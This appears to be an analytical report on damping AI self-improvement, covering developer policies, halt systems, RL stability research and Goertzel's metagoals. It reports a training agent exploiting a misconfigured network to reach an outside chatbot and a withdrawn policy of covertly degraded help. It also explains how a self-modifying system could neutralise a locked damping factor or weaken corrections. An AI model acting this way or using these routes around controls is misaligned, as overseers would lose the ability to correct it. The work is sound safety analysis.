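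Anthropic had problems with both the interval and the margin. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush to draw out a model's full abilities. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques for doing so, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. The problem with the margin matters more than the three-day delay. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and it acknowledged that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It relied on rough predictions and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

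So Anthropic knew how often it was reviewing its models but not whether that was often enough. Doubling the time limit without measuring B made the schedule easier to keep but didn't match it any better to the danger. The fourfold trigger still applied, but if annual growth was about 16-fold or less, it would not have required a review before the six-month limit.

The early policy restricted the models themselves. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have had to put those safeguards in place before going ahead with a model that reached a capability threshold. This limited where a series of updates could end up, but not the size of any one update.

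When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it reported that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Damping within one round of training would do nothing about this feedback delay. Developers would have to speed up the studies or delay the successor models.

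The new policy replaced the old triggers with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. It also automatically covers any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, such as developing its own successor.

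Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. For a riskier internal model, it has 30 days to publish one after recognising the risk. If effective compute grew 81-fold a year, it would grow 1.4-fold in those 30 days. A Risk Report can also describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication.

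These are duties to report, and version 3.4 doesn't require Anthropic to stop updating a model until a report is out. When staff start using a new internal model between reports, the next report examines whether that decision was reasonable. A Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about development and deployment, and the officer and the chief executive decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate. They can refuse, but the schedule doesn't specify how much change should lead them to do so. Anthropic also reserves the right to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

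Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes a further review before internal deployment. This is better timed than a report published after deployment, because an internal model can start to influence its successors as soon as staff use it for research. The report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, the maximum change per update is unknown, so a drift budget provides no guarantee.

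Anthropic has since gone further than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. The pause limits change for the public, but a laboratory can still use an unreleased model internally, and the self-improvement loop requires only internal use.

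Legislation could restrict the loop itself. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law with five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research as a separate question from whether a particular model is safe to deploy. The calculations above support that distinction. If progress doubles in speed, a six-monthly review can stop being adequate even if each model would pass on its own.

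### OpenAI's stage reviews and halt system

OpenAI holds its main reviews when it changes how it uses a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

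OpenAI uses different safeguards at each stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Before employees may use a model outside isolation, staff test how it behaves and how easy it is to monitor. Some of these tests replay records of real work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The tests matter because an internal model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and checks the warnings from internal use for signs that the underlying model's behaviour has shifted. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

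A stage review limits change more firmly than a Risk Report because the model can't move to the next stage without passing, but it doesn't limit how far the model changes within a stage. A research model can go through thousands of training updates before its first review, and a model such as Composer keeps changing after its public release, with no further stage boundary to trigger a review.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes the ideal form of this documentation, a full safety case argued from evidence as in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. The word "continuing" leaves open how many updates may pass before the documentation is due again, and a drift budget could supply that number.

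Within a stage, OpenAI depends on monitoring and on its ability to stop a model quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including the attempts a model learns from during reinforcement learning. The system halts output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene, and also halts output if the system itself fails. Reinforcement learning then has no new attempts to learn from, so in practice the self-updates should stop too.

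The 35-second delay comes from temporarily stored permission checks, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero. An incident on 20 September suggests that human review was slower than the automated steps. During training on a search task, an agent exploited a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

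Suppose, for illustration, that such a job made one training update a minute. A delay of two and a half hours would span 150 updates, while a delay of 35 seconds would span less than one. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human delay for that fault. This approach doesn't work for gradual drift, because no single event shows that the model has gone too far. Somebody has to set a limit in advance or take the time to decide case by case.

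Halting a run stops the deviation from growing and, unlike a correction, can't overshoot. But the deviation remains, so if staff restart the run with the same reward, the model continues to move in the same direction.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, combines reporting duties with a limit on releases. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models.

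Companies that sign the code choose when to run lighter evaluations during a model's life. They may set these trigger points by time, training compute, development stage or how many people have access, among other things. They also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and must update it if the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have materially changed its capabilities. For their most capable models, they must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

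The six-monthly update is only a report, but the rule for deliberate changes is stricter. If a company changes a model enough to require a new report, it must finish the risk assessment and the report before making the changed version available on the market. Signatories also agree to develop and release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The company makes that judgment itself, but having to finish the assessment first still limits when it can release a changed model.

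Whether the rule covers frequent small updates depends on the word "materially". Each of Composer's five-hourly updates might be too small to count as a material change, though a month of them could add up to one. The rule covers that cumulative change only if the company compares each version with the one in its last report.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's procedures for these obligations. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent human oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must update its assessment if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise the risk. OpenAI also reviews the framework at least once a year, but this review checks the procedures and doesn't limit any model.

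### Medical devices with approved room to change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the rule closest to a drift budget. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, which is impractical for software that learns from new data. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

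A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can cover changes that staff make and changes that the software makes automatically. Suppose a hospital monitor warns nurses when a patient's condition is about to deteriorate. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it to reduce false alarms, but to release the new version only if it still catches at least 95% of real emergencies on a specified test. Using the monitor for a new purpose outside the plan would require a new application.

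Testing every released version against the same fixed criteria limits the total change but not the size of each step. The manufacturer can make one large update or a hundred small ones, as long as each released version passes. Nobody needs to know δ, because each test measures the device against the total budget. The measurement is also much easier. In the Composer example, 475 requests were enough to detect a five-point fall, while checking the permitted change per update took 190,000.

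The law also prevents one kind of moving baseline. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes made under the plan.

Frequent updates make fixed criteria less reliable, since every test gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. Suppose Cursor required Composer to refuse at least 90% of 475 malware requests, and the true refusal rate had fallen to 88%. Each such version would have about a 9% chance of passing. If Cursor tested 33 of them in a week, each on fresh requests, the chance that at least one passed would be about 95%. A developer who updates often therefore needs a stricter pass mark or a longer test, and should investigate a failure before trying again.

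Writing the criteria is the harder problem. A hospital monitor performs one task, so its manufacturer can list most of the ways its performance could get worse. Composer edits files and runs commands on many kinds of projects, and a model that learns to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. An FDA-style plan for such a model could reliably limit the behaviours it lists. For everything else, the developer would still depend on smaller updates, monitoring and reviewers who look for problems nobody anticipated.

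## What does damping cost in capability and competitive position?

Damping slows a loop most when the loop would have settled smoothly without it. Applying only a share α of each change then multiplies the number of updates needed by about 1/α. In a loop that overshoots, undamped updates partly reverse each other, so some damping helps the loop settle faster. The table shows how many updates it takes to shrink a small deviation to less than 1% of its original size.

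| Multiplier λ | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 90 | 459 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 17 | 90 |
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 44 |
| −0.5 | 7 | 4 | 29 |
| −0.9 | 44 | 2 | 22 |
| −2 | never | 7 | 13 |

The 1/α rule works best when each undamped update closes only a little of the gap. With λ = 0.9, damping at α = 0.1 requires about ten times as many updates. With λ = 0, one undamped update is enough, while the same damping requires 44. With λ = −0.9, the same damping requires half as many updates as no damping.

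For Composer, Cursor's coding model, a loop with λ = 0.5 would settle in 35 hours without damping and in almost 19 days with α = 0.1. The total cost would also rise, because a small update costs about as much as a large one. Cursor would still have to collect reactions, train on them and test the result every time. Anderson acceleration could reduce the delay, but only by letting the system jump to versions that don't lie between the old one and the proposed one.

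### What looser limits gain

The best measurements of what developers lose by damping come from reasoning training, but many of them concern the KL penalty, which is an anchor, rather than clipping, which is closer to damping. Developers often drop the penalty but keep clipping.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that later studies often use as a baseline, removes one form of damping and loosens another. It raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition to 50%, from 30% with ordinary GRPO. The recipe omits the KL penalty on the argument that long reasoning takes a model far from its starting point anyway, but no run isolates the effect of that choice. Loosening the clipping limit, so that a token's probability could rise by 28% per update instead of 20%, took the score from 36% to 38%. Skipping problems that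 the model always solved or always failed added eight points, so looser clipping accounted for a fairly small part of the improvement.

Studies that vary the strength of the penalty anchoring a model to its reference mostly find that the penalty lowers accuracy. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a penalty with a weight of 0.001 pulled the model back towards its reference during the second stage of training, and the model's AIME score stopped improving much. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports better results with a weight of 0.0001 than with 0.001. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried weights from 0.05 to 1 on two models with seven and eight billion parameters, and heavier penalties generally lowered accuracy.

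A model trained without an anchoring penalty can lose abilities that the training doesn't reward. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text. Removing the penalty made a model learn reasoning tasks faster and better but left it worse on general benchmarks. A laboratory that compares itself with rivals only on reasoning scores would miss that decline.

### When a tighter limit pays for itself

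Removing the limit on individual updates can ruin a training run. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve. Without a trust region, training eventually collapsed, even though the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was tiny. At most 0.5% of the updates caused the collapse. These lowered the probability of a token in a wrong answer by more than 50 percentage points, and blocking them was enough to keep training stable.

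A limit that targets the dangerous updates can therefore have very little effect on capability. Ordinary clipping targets them less precisely because it mostly constrains the probabilities of rare tokens. When the researchers stopped clipping tokens with probabilities below 10%, the model learned substantially faster. Their own method, which limits the absolute change in a token's probability, learned faster than clipping and reached higher scores in most tests.

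Training with strong damping can even reach the best policy sooner than training without damping. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* with an example where the model initially gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time. Undamped training first shifts probability towards answers that are merely good. The average reward rises throughout, but the best answer becomes so rare that the model hardly ever learns from it. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best reward then grows exponentially with 1/√ε.

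Anchoring to the original model doesn't solve this, because an anchor weak enough to let the model reach the best policy is too weak to prevent the early decline. A strong penalty on distance from a recent version does work, with the reference reset to the latest version at intervals. Each stretch of training makes only a local improvement, but the whole sequence needs far fewer steps. The proof covers simplified models whose internal features stay frozen.

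Experiments also favor resetting the anchor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a penalty that weakened each round, chosen so that both methods should in theory reach the same final model. Resets gave better results, so the path of training affects the outcome even when the theoretical endpoint is the same. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also recommends resets, because a fixed penalty can come to dominate training and shrink the updates to almost nothing. The drawback for safety is that every reset moves the anchor, so the method recovers capability by giving up the limit on total change.

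Reusing a model's earlier correct solutions is another way to keep training stable. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model at its peak and continued training it with a penalty on distance from that reference version. Penalty weights up to 0.1 only delayed the fall in its test score, and a weight of 1 prevented the fall but also stopped the model from improving. When they added one correct solution from the reference version to each group of training answers, the model stayed stable and kept learning.

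Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, replayed successful solutions from earlier in the same training run. Without replay, an eight-billion-parameter model gained an average of 28.2 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems over the course of training but later lost 17.5 of them. With replay it gained only 22.1 but lost only 4.5, and it finished at 41.3% instead of 34.4%. In a separate test of step sizes, standard training collapsed at the two largest learning rates. Replay reliably prevented this, while a KL penalty didn't. Replay may therefore let a developer take large steps without collapse. These results apply to tasks with checkable answers, where a solution that was correct earlier in training is still correct. If the reward is wrong, replay would also preserve the bad habits it rewarded.

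### Repairs slow down too

Damping slows repairs as much as it slows harmful changes. Suppose a faulty reward has lowered Composer's editing rate by 20 points, and one undamped update with a corrected reward would restore it. With α = 0.1, the rate is still about 2 points too low after 22 updates, which take more than four days.

The loss is smaller than it looks if damping also slowed the fault's growth. Suppose the reward lowers the rate by one point per undamped update, and staff take 24 updates to notice. The undamped model is 24 points off by then, and the damped one only 2.4. During the repair, the damped model has a tenth of the error for about ten times as long, so the total harm is the same. Before the repair, it did only a tenth of the harm. If the fault was there from the start, for example if somebody discovers a way to make Composer reveal passwords, damping only slows the repair.

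A developer could avoid much of the delay by damping new changes but not reversals to an approved version. A full reversal restores a model that staff have already tested, while a damped one would produce an untested blend of the faulty and approved versions.

The exemption should cover only exact restorations. If it covered anything a laboratory called a repair, most changes could qualify, and a newly trained repair can have side effects like any other update. For an agent that rewrites itself, the restoration must include its memory and tools, since a tool that leaks private details will keep leaking them after the weights are restored. Staff must also fix the cause of the drift before updates resume, or the system will drift again and need another restoration.

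### Do small steps make training data stale?

Cursor's engineers warn that training on reactions to an older version of Composer encourages over-optimisation. This is an argument against long delays between collecting data and training on them if the model is updated in the meantime, but not against small steps, which keep the model closer to the version that produced the data. Longer intervals between updates don't cause the problem either, provided that each update uses only data from the version then in use.

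Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how delay limits step size. They trained Llama models with one and three billion parameters on answers from a separate copy of the model, and replaced that copy with the latest version only every S updates. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S, so replacing the copy a quarter as often requires steps about a quarter as large. The limit on late corrections shrinks with delay in much the same way.

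Smaller steps helped only if they brought the run below that limit. Above it, halving the learning rate about doubled the number of updates before collapse, so the model moved about as far in total before it failed. Because rewards rose for longer, a developer could easily conclude that the smaller steps had prevented the collapse.

Delay can also do harm before training collapses, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that admitting older data slows early learning. A uniformly small limit on updates isn't ideal, because it also holds back learning from fresh data. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead tightens the limit as the data get older. The KL penalty lowered accuracy with fresh data, but in the experiments by Shah and colleagues it steadied training on stale data at delay settings of 5, 10 and 20 when calculated in two of the four ways they tried.

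Even with fresh data, a damped model still follows changes in the world more slowly, for example when programmers switch to a new library.

### How long a lead lasts

Laboratories already use as much damping as stable training needs, because it pays. The competitive cost comes from any damping beyond that. Suppose a rival is three months behind, and the leader slows down by a factor s. Each month, the rival makes a full month's progress and the leader only 1/s of a month's, so the gap closes by 1 − 1/s. The lead is gone after

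3/(1 − 1/s) = 3s/(s − 1) months

If the leader has a three-month lead, a complete pause would use it up in three months. Halving its pace would make the lead last six months, slowing by a fifth (s = 1.25) would make it last 15, and slowing tenfold would make it last 3.3. So if progress slows in proportion to α, damping with α = 0.1 would use up the lead almost as fast as stopping.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity, which would take 12 to 14 months to close if the leader slowed to half pace. Other closed laboratories may be much closer to the leader than Kimi is, and unreleased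 models could make the true gaps longer or shorter.

The formula assumes that damping slows all of the leader's progress and that the rival's pace doesn't change. If half of the leader's progress comes from sources outside the damped loop, such as new chips, then halving the speed of the loop lowers the overall pace only to 75%, and a three-month lead lasts a year. The lead also lasts a year if the leader runs at half pace and the rival, which partly copies the leader, slows to 75%. But if the leader runs at half pace and the rival's own AI makes it 1.5 times as fast, the lead is gone in three months.

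Under the original assumptions, one laboratory can't delay the frontier by more than its lead, however gradually it slows down. When the rival catches up, the leader is exactly three months behind where it would have been, and from then on the rival's progress determines the frontier. The three-month delay might still be worthwhile if the leader used it to finish a particular safety test.

Each efficiency gain that a developer forgoes through damping multiplies the computing power it needs to match a rival that adopts that gain. Willison (2026) transcribed part of a video for investors in which Anthropic describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train the same model with less computing power. A fourfold multiplier cuts the requirement from 100 units to 25, and successive multipliers compound. If each discovery doubles efficiency, a rival that adopts four becomes 16 times as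 efficient, while a leader that adopts only two becomes four times as efficient. The leader then needs four times as many chips as the rival to train an equal model.

### Anthropic's conditional slowdown

Anthropic's answer to this problem is to slow down only if its rivals do. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development while society and alignment research catch up. The company expects it would take part if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions. It would also require an agreement on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

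The hard part of a damping agreement would be verifying compliance. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that they use general-purpose equipment, and that a laboratory that secretly continued training could take the lead. The inspections and trust behind earlier arms-control treaties took decades to build. Damping would probably be even harder to verify than a pause, because an inspector can in principle tell a busy data centre from an idle one, but can't tell from outside whether a laboratory is applying all of each change or a tenth of it.

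A single laboratory could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this "accomplishes much less", because it would change who leads without creating a wider process for deciding what to do. The company had made a similar argument in February, when it loosened its safety policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The lead calculation supports the weaker claim that stopping alone helps for about as long as the lead lasts.

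### The case against slowing down

Some critics doubt that Anthropic means it. The proposal came days after the company confidentially filed to go public, and Nolan reports suspicions that it was meant to stir up excitement. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it uses safety rules to hold back competitors. Anthropic rejects the accusation. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the proposal is sincere and calls a slowdown "literally impossible" because Elon Musk, for one, would never agree. If he is right, Anthropic gives up nothing by making its conditional promise, and the promise deserves little credit until the company proposes specific terms. Anthropic's argument about rivals could still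 be correct, whatever its motives.

Giansiracusa is also unconcerned, arguing that the increase in AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". That was a fair reading of the June figures on code, but Anthropic's later figures on Claude's share of its research make it harder to defend.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, opposes a slowdown for a different reason. In a thread that Willison quotes, he argues that self-improvement should be open to as many people as possible because the greater danger is one company gaining too much power. He adds that a leading company that sincerely wanted to slow down could stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic had just announced nearly the opposite policy, under which its new model would covertly give less effective help to outsiders working on frontier AI development,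 but it withdrew the policy after researchers protested.

Howard's rule would weaken the leading laboratory's self-improvement loop, and outsiders could check half of the rule, since they would know whether they had access to the best model. The frontier would still advance, contrary to Howard's claim that it would by definition stop. The second-placed laboratory could use the best model to overtake the leader, and would then have to hand its own model to the next laboratory. Laboratories would take turns in the lead, and power would be spread more widely.

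## Who sets the damping, and would a self-improving system keep it?

The damping factor α is usually a number in a training script, and a system that can rewrite the script can change the number. At Anthropic, people still approve changes to such scripts, but Claude already writes most of the company's code. Anyone making a safety argument that assumes α is constant therefore has to explain why it would stay that way.

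### When α changes along with the system

If updates can alter α, the developer has to check whether the pair (x, α) is stable, not just x. For example, the loop with λ = −2, in which staff correct Composer's rate of clarifying questions three times too strongly, is stable while α is below 2/3. If α starts at 0.1 and each update raises it by 10%, α passes 2/3 on the 20th update and the loop becomes unstable.

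| Updates so far | α | Multiplier for the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 13 | 0.35 | −0.04 |
| 19 | 0.61 | −0.83 |
| 20 | 0.67 | −1.02 |
| 24 | 0.98 | −1.95 |

α crosses the limit after 20 updates. At one update every five hours, that takes just over four days, so a weekly review would come too late.

Until α reaches 1/3, each increase makes the deviation shrink faster, so anyone judging the increases by their results would approve them. Without chance errors, the deviation would be less than a billionth of its original size when α crosses the limit, so the loop would appear to be working best just as it became unstable. In practice, chance errors would leave some deviation. If a tenth of a percentage point remains at update 20 and α stops rising at 1, the deviation passes one point at update 26 and nine points at update 29.

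Let g be the rule that turns the current α into the next one. Near a fixed point of T, the system and α together have two multipliers. One is 1 − α(1 − λ), and the other is the slope of g, which is the share of a small change in α that carries over to the next update. Both must be below 1 in size. They can be checked separately because α only scales the change T proposes, which is zero at the fixed point. In the example the slope is 1.1, so α moves further from its own fixed value with each update. The rule "new α = 0.5α + 0.1" is safe, since α settles at 0.2. The rule "new α = 0.5α + 0.4" settles just as smoothly, but at 0.8, where the deviation from T's fixed point grows by 40% per update.

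Lowering α can be dangerous too. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that can change how it updates, or which edits it accepts, can keep performing well while weakening future corrections. Suppose staff find a flaw that a single undamped correction would remove, but α starts at 0.1 and falls by 10% after every update. About 36% of the flaw will remain no matter how many corrections staff make.

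### Models that choose their own step size

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a one-billion-parameter Llama model set its own step size when training on visual puzzles. For each puzzle, the model chose the learning rate (the size of each training step), how many times to train on the examples and how to vary them. The researchers trained a copy with those settings and rewarded the choice if the copy solved the puzzle. After the model had learned from these rewards, 72.5% of its choices on eight new puzzles led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. All eight could be solved with settings chosen by people, but the researchers had picked the puzzles for that reason.

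The reward depended on the answer, so nothing in it favoured small steps. To save computation, Zweiger and colleagues discarded any choice that needed more than 375 training steps, which limited the number of steps but not their size. They also adapted the model to each puzzle separately, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a chosen step size shapes the model that makes the next choice.

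Coding agents also tune step sizes for other models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave an agent a script that trains a small language model and let it edit the script freely. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, published by Garry's List, reports that the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. It raised one learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008 and another from 0.6 to 0.8, but it also added a warm-up and lengthened the cooldown, which are phases with smaller steps. The agent was changing another model's training rather than updating itself, but the result suggests that an agent will adjust step size like any other setting, in whichever direction improves the score.

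### Would a system have its own reason to hold back?

There is an old argument that an agent will protect its goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves a version of this for agents that judge the future by their current goals and foresee the effects of modifying themselves. An agent that doesn't know it can modify itself may do so by accident, and one built to maximise its immediate reward has an incentive to change its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that several standard kinds of reinforcement learning agent don't meet the two conditions of that proof.

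Even if a self-improving agent would protect its goals, it wouldn't necessarily protect α. It would keep strong damping only if it expected larger updates to change its goals.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks that capable AI systems would probably see self-improvement as a threat to their own goals. An AI building a more capable successor faces the same problem as people building AI, since the successor may pursue something else and compete for resources. Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same rule gets credit only for its own and becomes a rival. Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. An AI that recognises the danger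 before it can align a successor should hold back. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time near human level, at least if the decision is left to the AIs.

There is little sign so far that an AI would hold back from self-improvement to protect its goals, since Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research. People direct that work, so it doesn't test what an AI would choose freely, but a developer still can't rely on reluctance to slow self-improvement. Damping might even weaken that reluctance, because an AI that would refuse one drastic rewrite might accept a hundred changes that each seem too small to threaten its goals. An AI that did hold back to protect its goals would have the same reason to resist correction if those goals were already wrong.

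### Goertzel's goals about goals

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes giving the system the limit as a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change. The system would spend most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some on the metagoal.

The first kind of metagoal aims at stable goals. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, let d measure the distance between two sets of goals, and let N be the time between comparisons. The system should modify itself only in ways that satisfy

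d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N))

where c is a fixed number below 1. Each change in goals must therefore be smaller than c times the last. With c = 0.9, a change of 1 unit can lead to further changes of at most 0.9, 0.81 and so on, or 9 units in total. Goertzel then uses the contraction theorem to argue that the system approaches a single stable condition. Because the world is unpredictable, this condition is a probability distribution over possible states, in which the goals still fluctuate slightly.

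The second kind lets goals keep changing at a moderate pace. In one version, the system estimates how much its goals could plausibly vary over a period and brings that figure closer to a target at each step. Another version caps every change in goals at a fixed size k and relies on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees at least one fixed point under three conditions:

- The update is continuous, so a small change in the system makes only a small difference to the next version.
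- The set of permitted systems is convex, so a blend of two permitted systems is also permitted.
- The set is compact, which roughly means that a finite list of examples can come close to every system in it, and that updates never leave it.

Schauder's theorem doesn't provide a way to reach the fixed point. A quarter turn of a disc, for instance, meets all three conditions, but repeating it brings no point closer to the centre, which is the fixed point. Goertzel therefore has the system search for a fixed point by simulating many possible modifications and looking more closely wherever the resulting version resembles the current one. This search takes so much computing power that Goertzel expects it to suit later, better-resourced systems.

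Goertzel also loosens the metagoals in stages. At first only the ordinary goals can change. Then the metagoal can change too, within similar limits, and finally so can d, with the old measure used to judge the new one. Goertzel allows this last change because a more intelligent system should find better ways to compare goals. But changing d undermines the fixed cap. If each revision of d shrinks all distances by 5%, then after 14 revisions a change twice as large fits under the same k. The contraction rule avoids this problem because it compares two distances using the same measure, but it would fail if d stopped counting some important difference altogether.

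### Does the contraction follow from the metagoal?

Goertzel only sketches the proofs, as the abstract acknowledges, and the sketch has a gap at its most important step. The contraction theorem requires any two starting states to move closer together, whereas the metagoal requires successive changes along one path to get smaller. Goertzel argues that the metagoal implies the contraction, but this doesn't follow.

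Suppose a single number describes a system's goals, and two copies start at −1 and 1. The first moves down by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, while the second moves up by the same amounts. Both obey the metagoal with c = 0.6, but they approach −3 and 3, three times as far apart as they began. Obeying the metagoal therefore doesn't imply the contraction, which is an extra assumption.

If a system always obeys the metagoal, its goals still settle, but where they settle depends on where they started and which way they moved. The rule also has the awkward side effect of permitting a large change after an outside event shifts the goals. With c = 0.9, a shift of 10 units allows a next change of almost 9.

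The Schauder version has a different weakness, which is that a fixed distribution doesn't imply fixed goals. A well-shuffled pack of cards, for example, has the same distribution after every shuffle, although the order changes. The cap k limits the size of each change but not their sum. Compactness does limit the total range, and Goertzel suggests that hardware restrictions would provide compactness, but the same data centre can run systems with very different goals.

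Goertzel acknowledges much of this and lists seven ways the contraction could fail, including random shocks, a poor choice of d, and self-modifications that gradually wear away the metagoal. Goertzel also favours a hybrid that lets the system set aside both kinds of metagoal if it seems unable to survive or grow under them. That is a serious weakness in a safety measure, because the system would decide when the exception applied.

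### The case for limits outside the system

Goertzel doubts that fixed limits would hold, and so prefers metagoals. A system's adaptable parts would find ways around its fixed ones, and the system could persuade or bribe people or other AIs to lift a restriction. AI guardians would help only if their motives were good. Goertzel also considers human values too ambiguous and changeable for a precise copy of them to work as a permanent goal.

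The first of these doubts is easy to confirm for damping. Suppose a developer locks α at 0.1 but the system can rewrite the update map. It can then propose changes ten times as large, and the damped update becomes

x + 0.1 × 10 × (T(x) − x) = T(x)

which is the original update with no damping. This requires no deception, since a system that tunes its training for speed could arrive at it by trial and error. A developer therefore has to limit the change that is finally applied, and not just the share.

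But a self-modifying system can also work around a metagoal, so the objection applies to Goertzel's proposal as well. The gate described in Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, has the same problem. It accepts an edit only if the edit improves test results by a set margin and keeps the system within a fixed limit on complexity, and the guarantee fails if the agent can loosen the gate. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* suggests making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside or adding a second gate to guard the first, but doesn't claim to solve the problem of who guards the last gate. With outside enforcement, it would at least be people.

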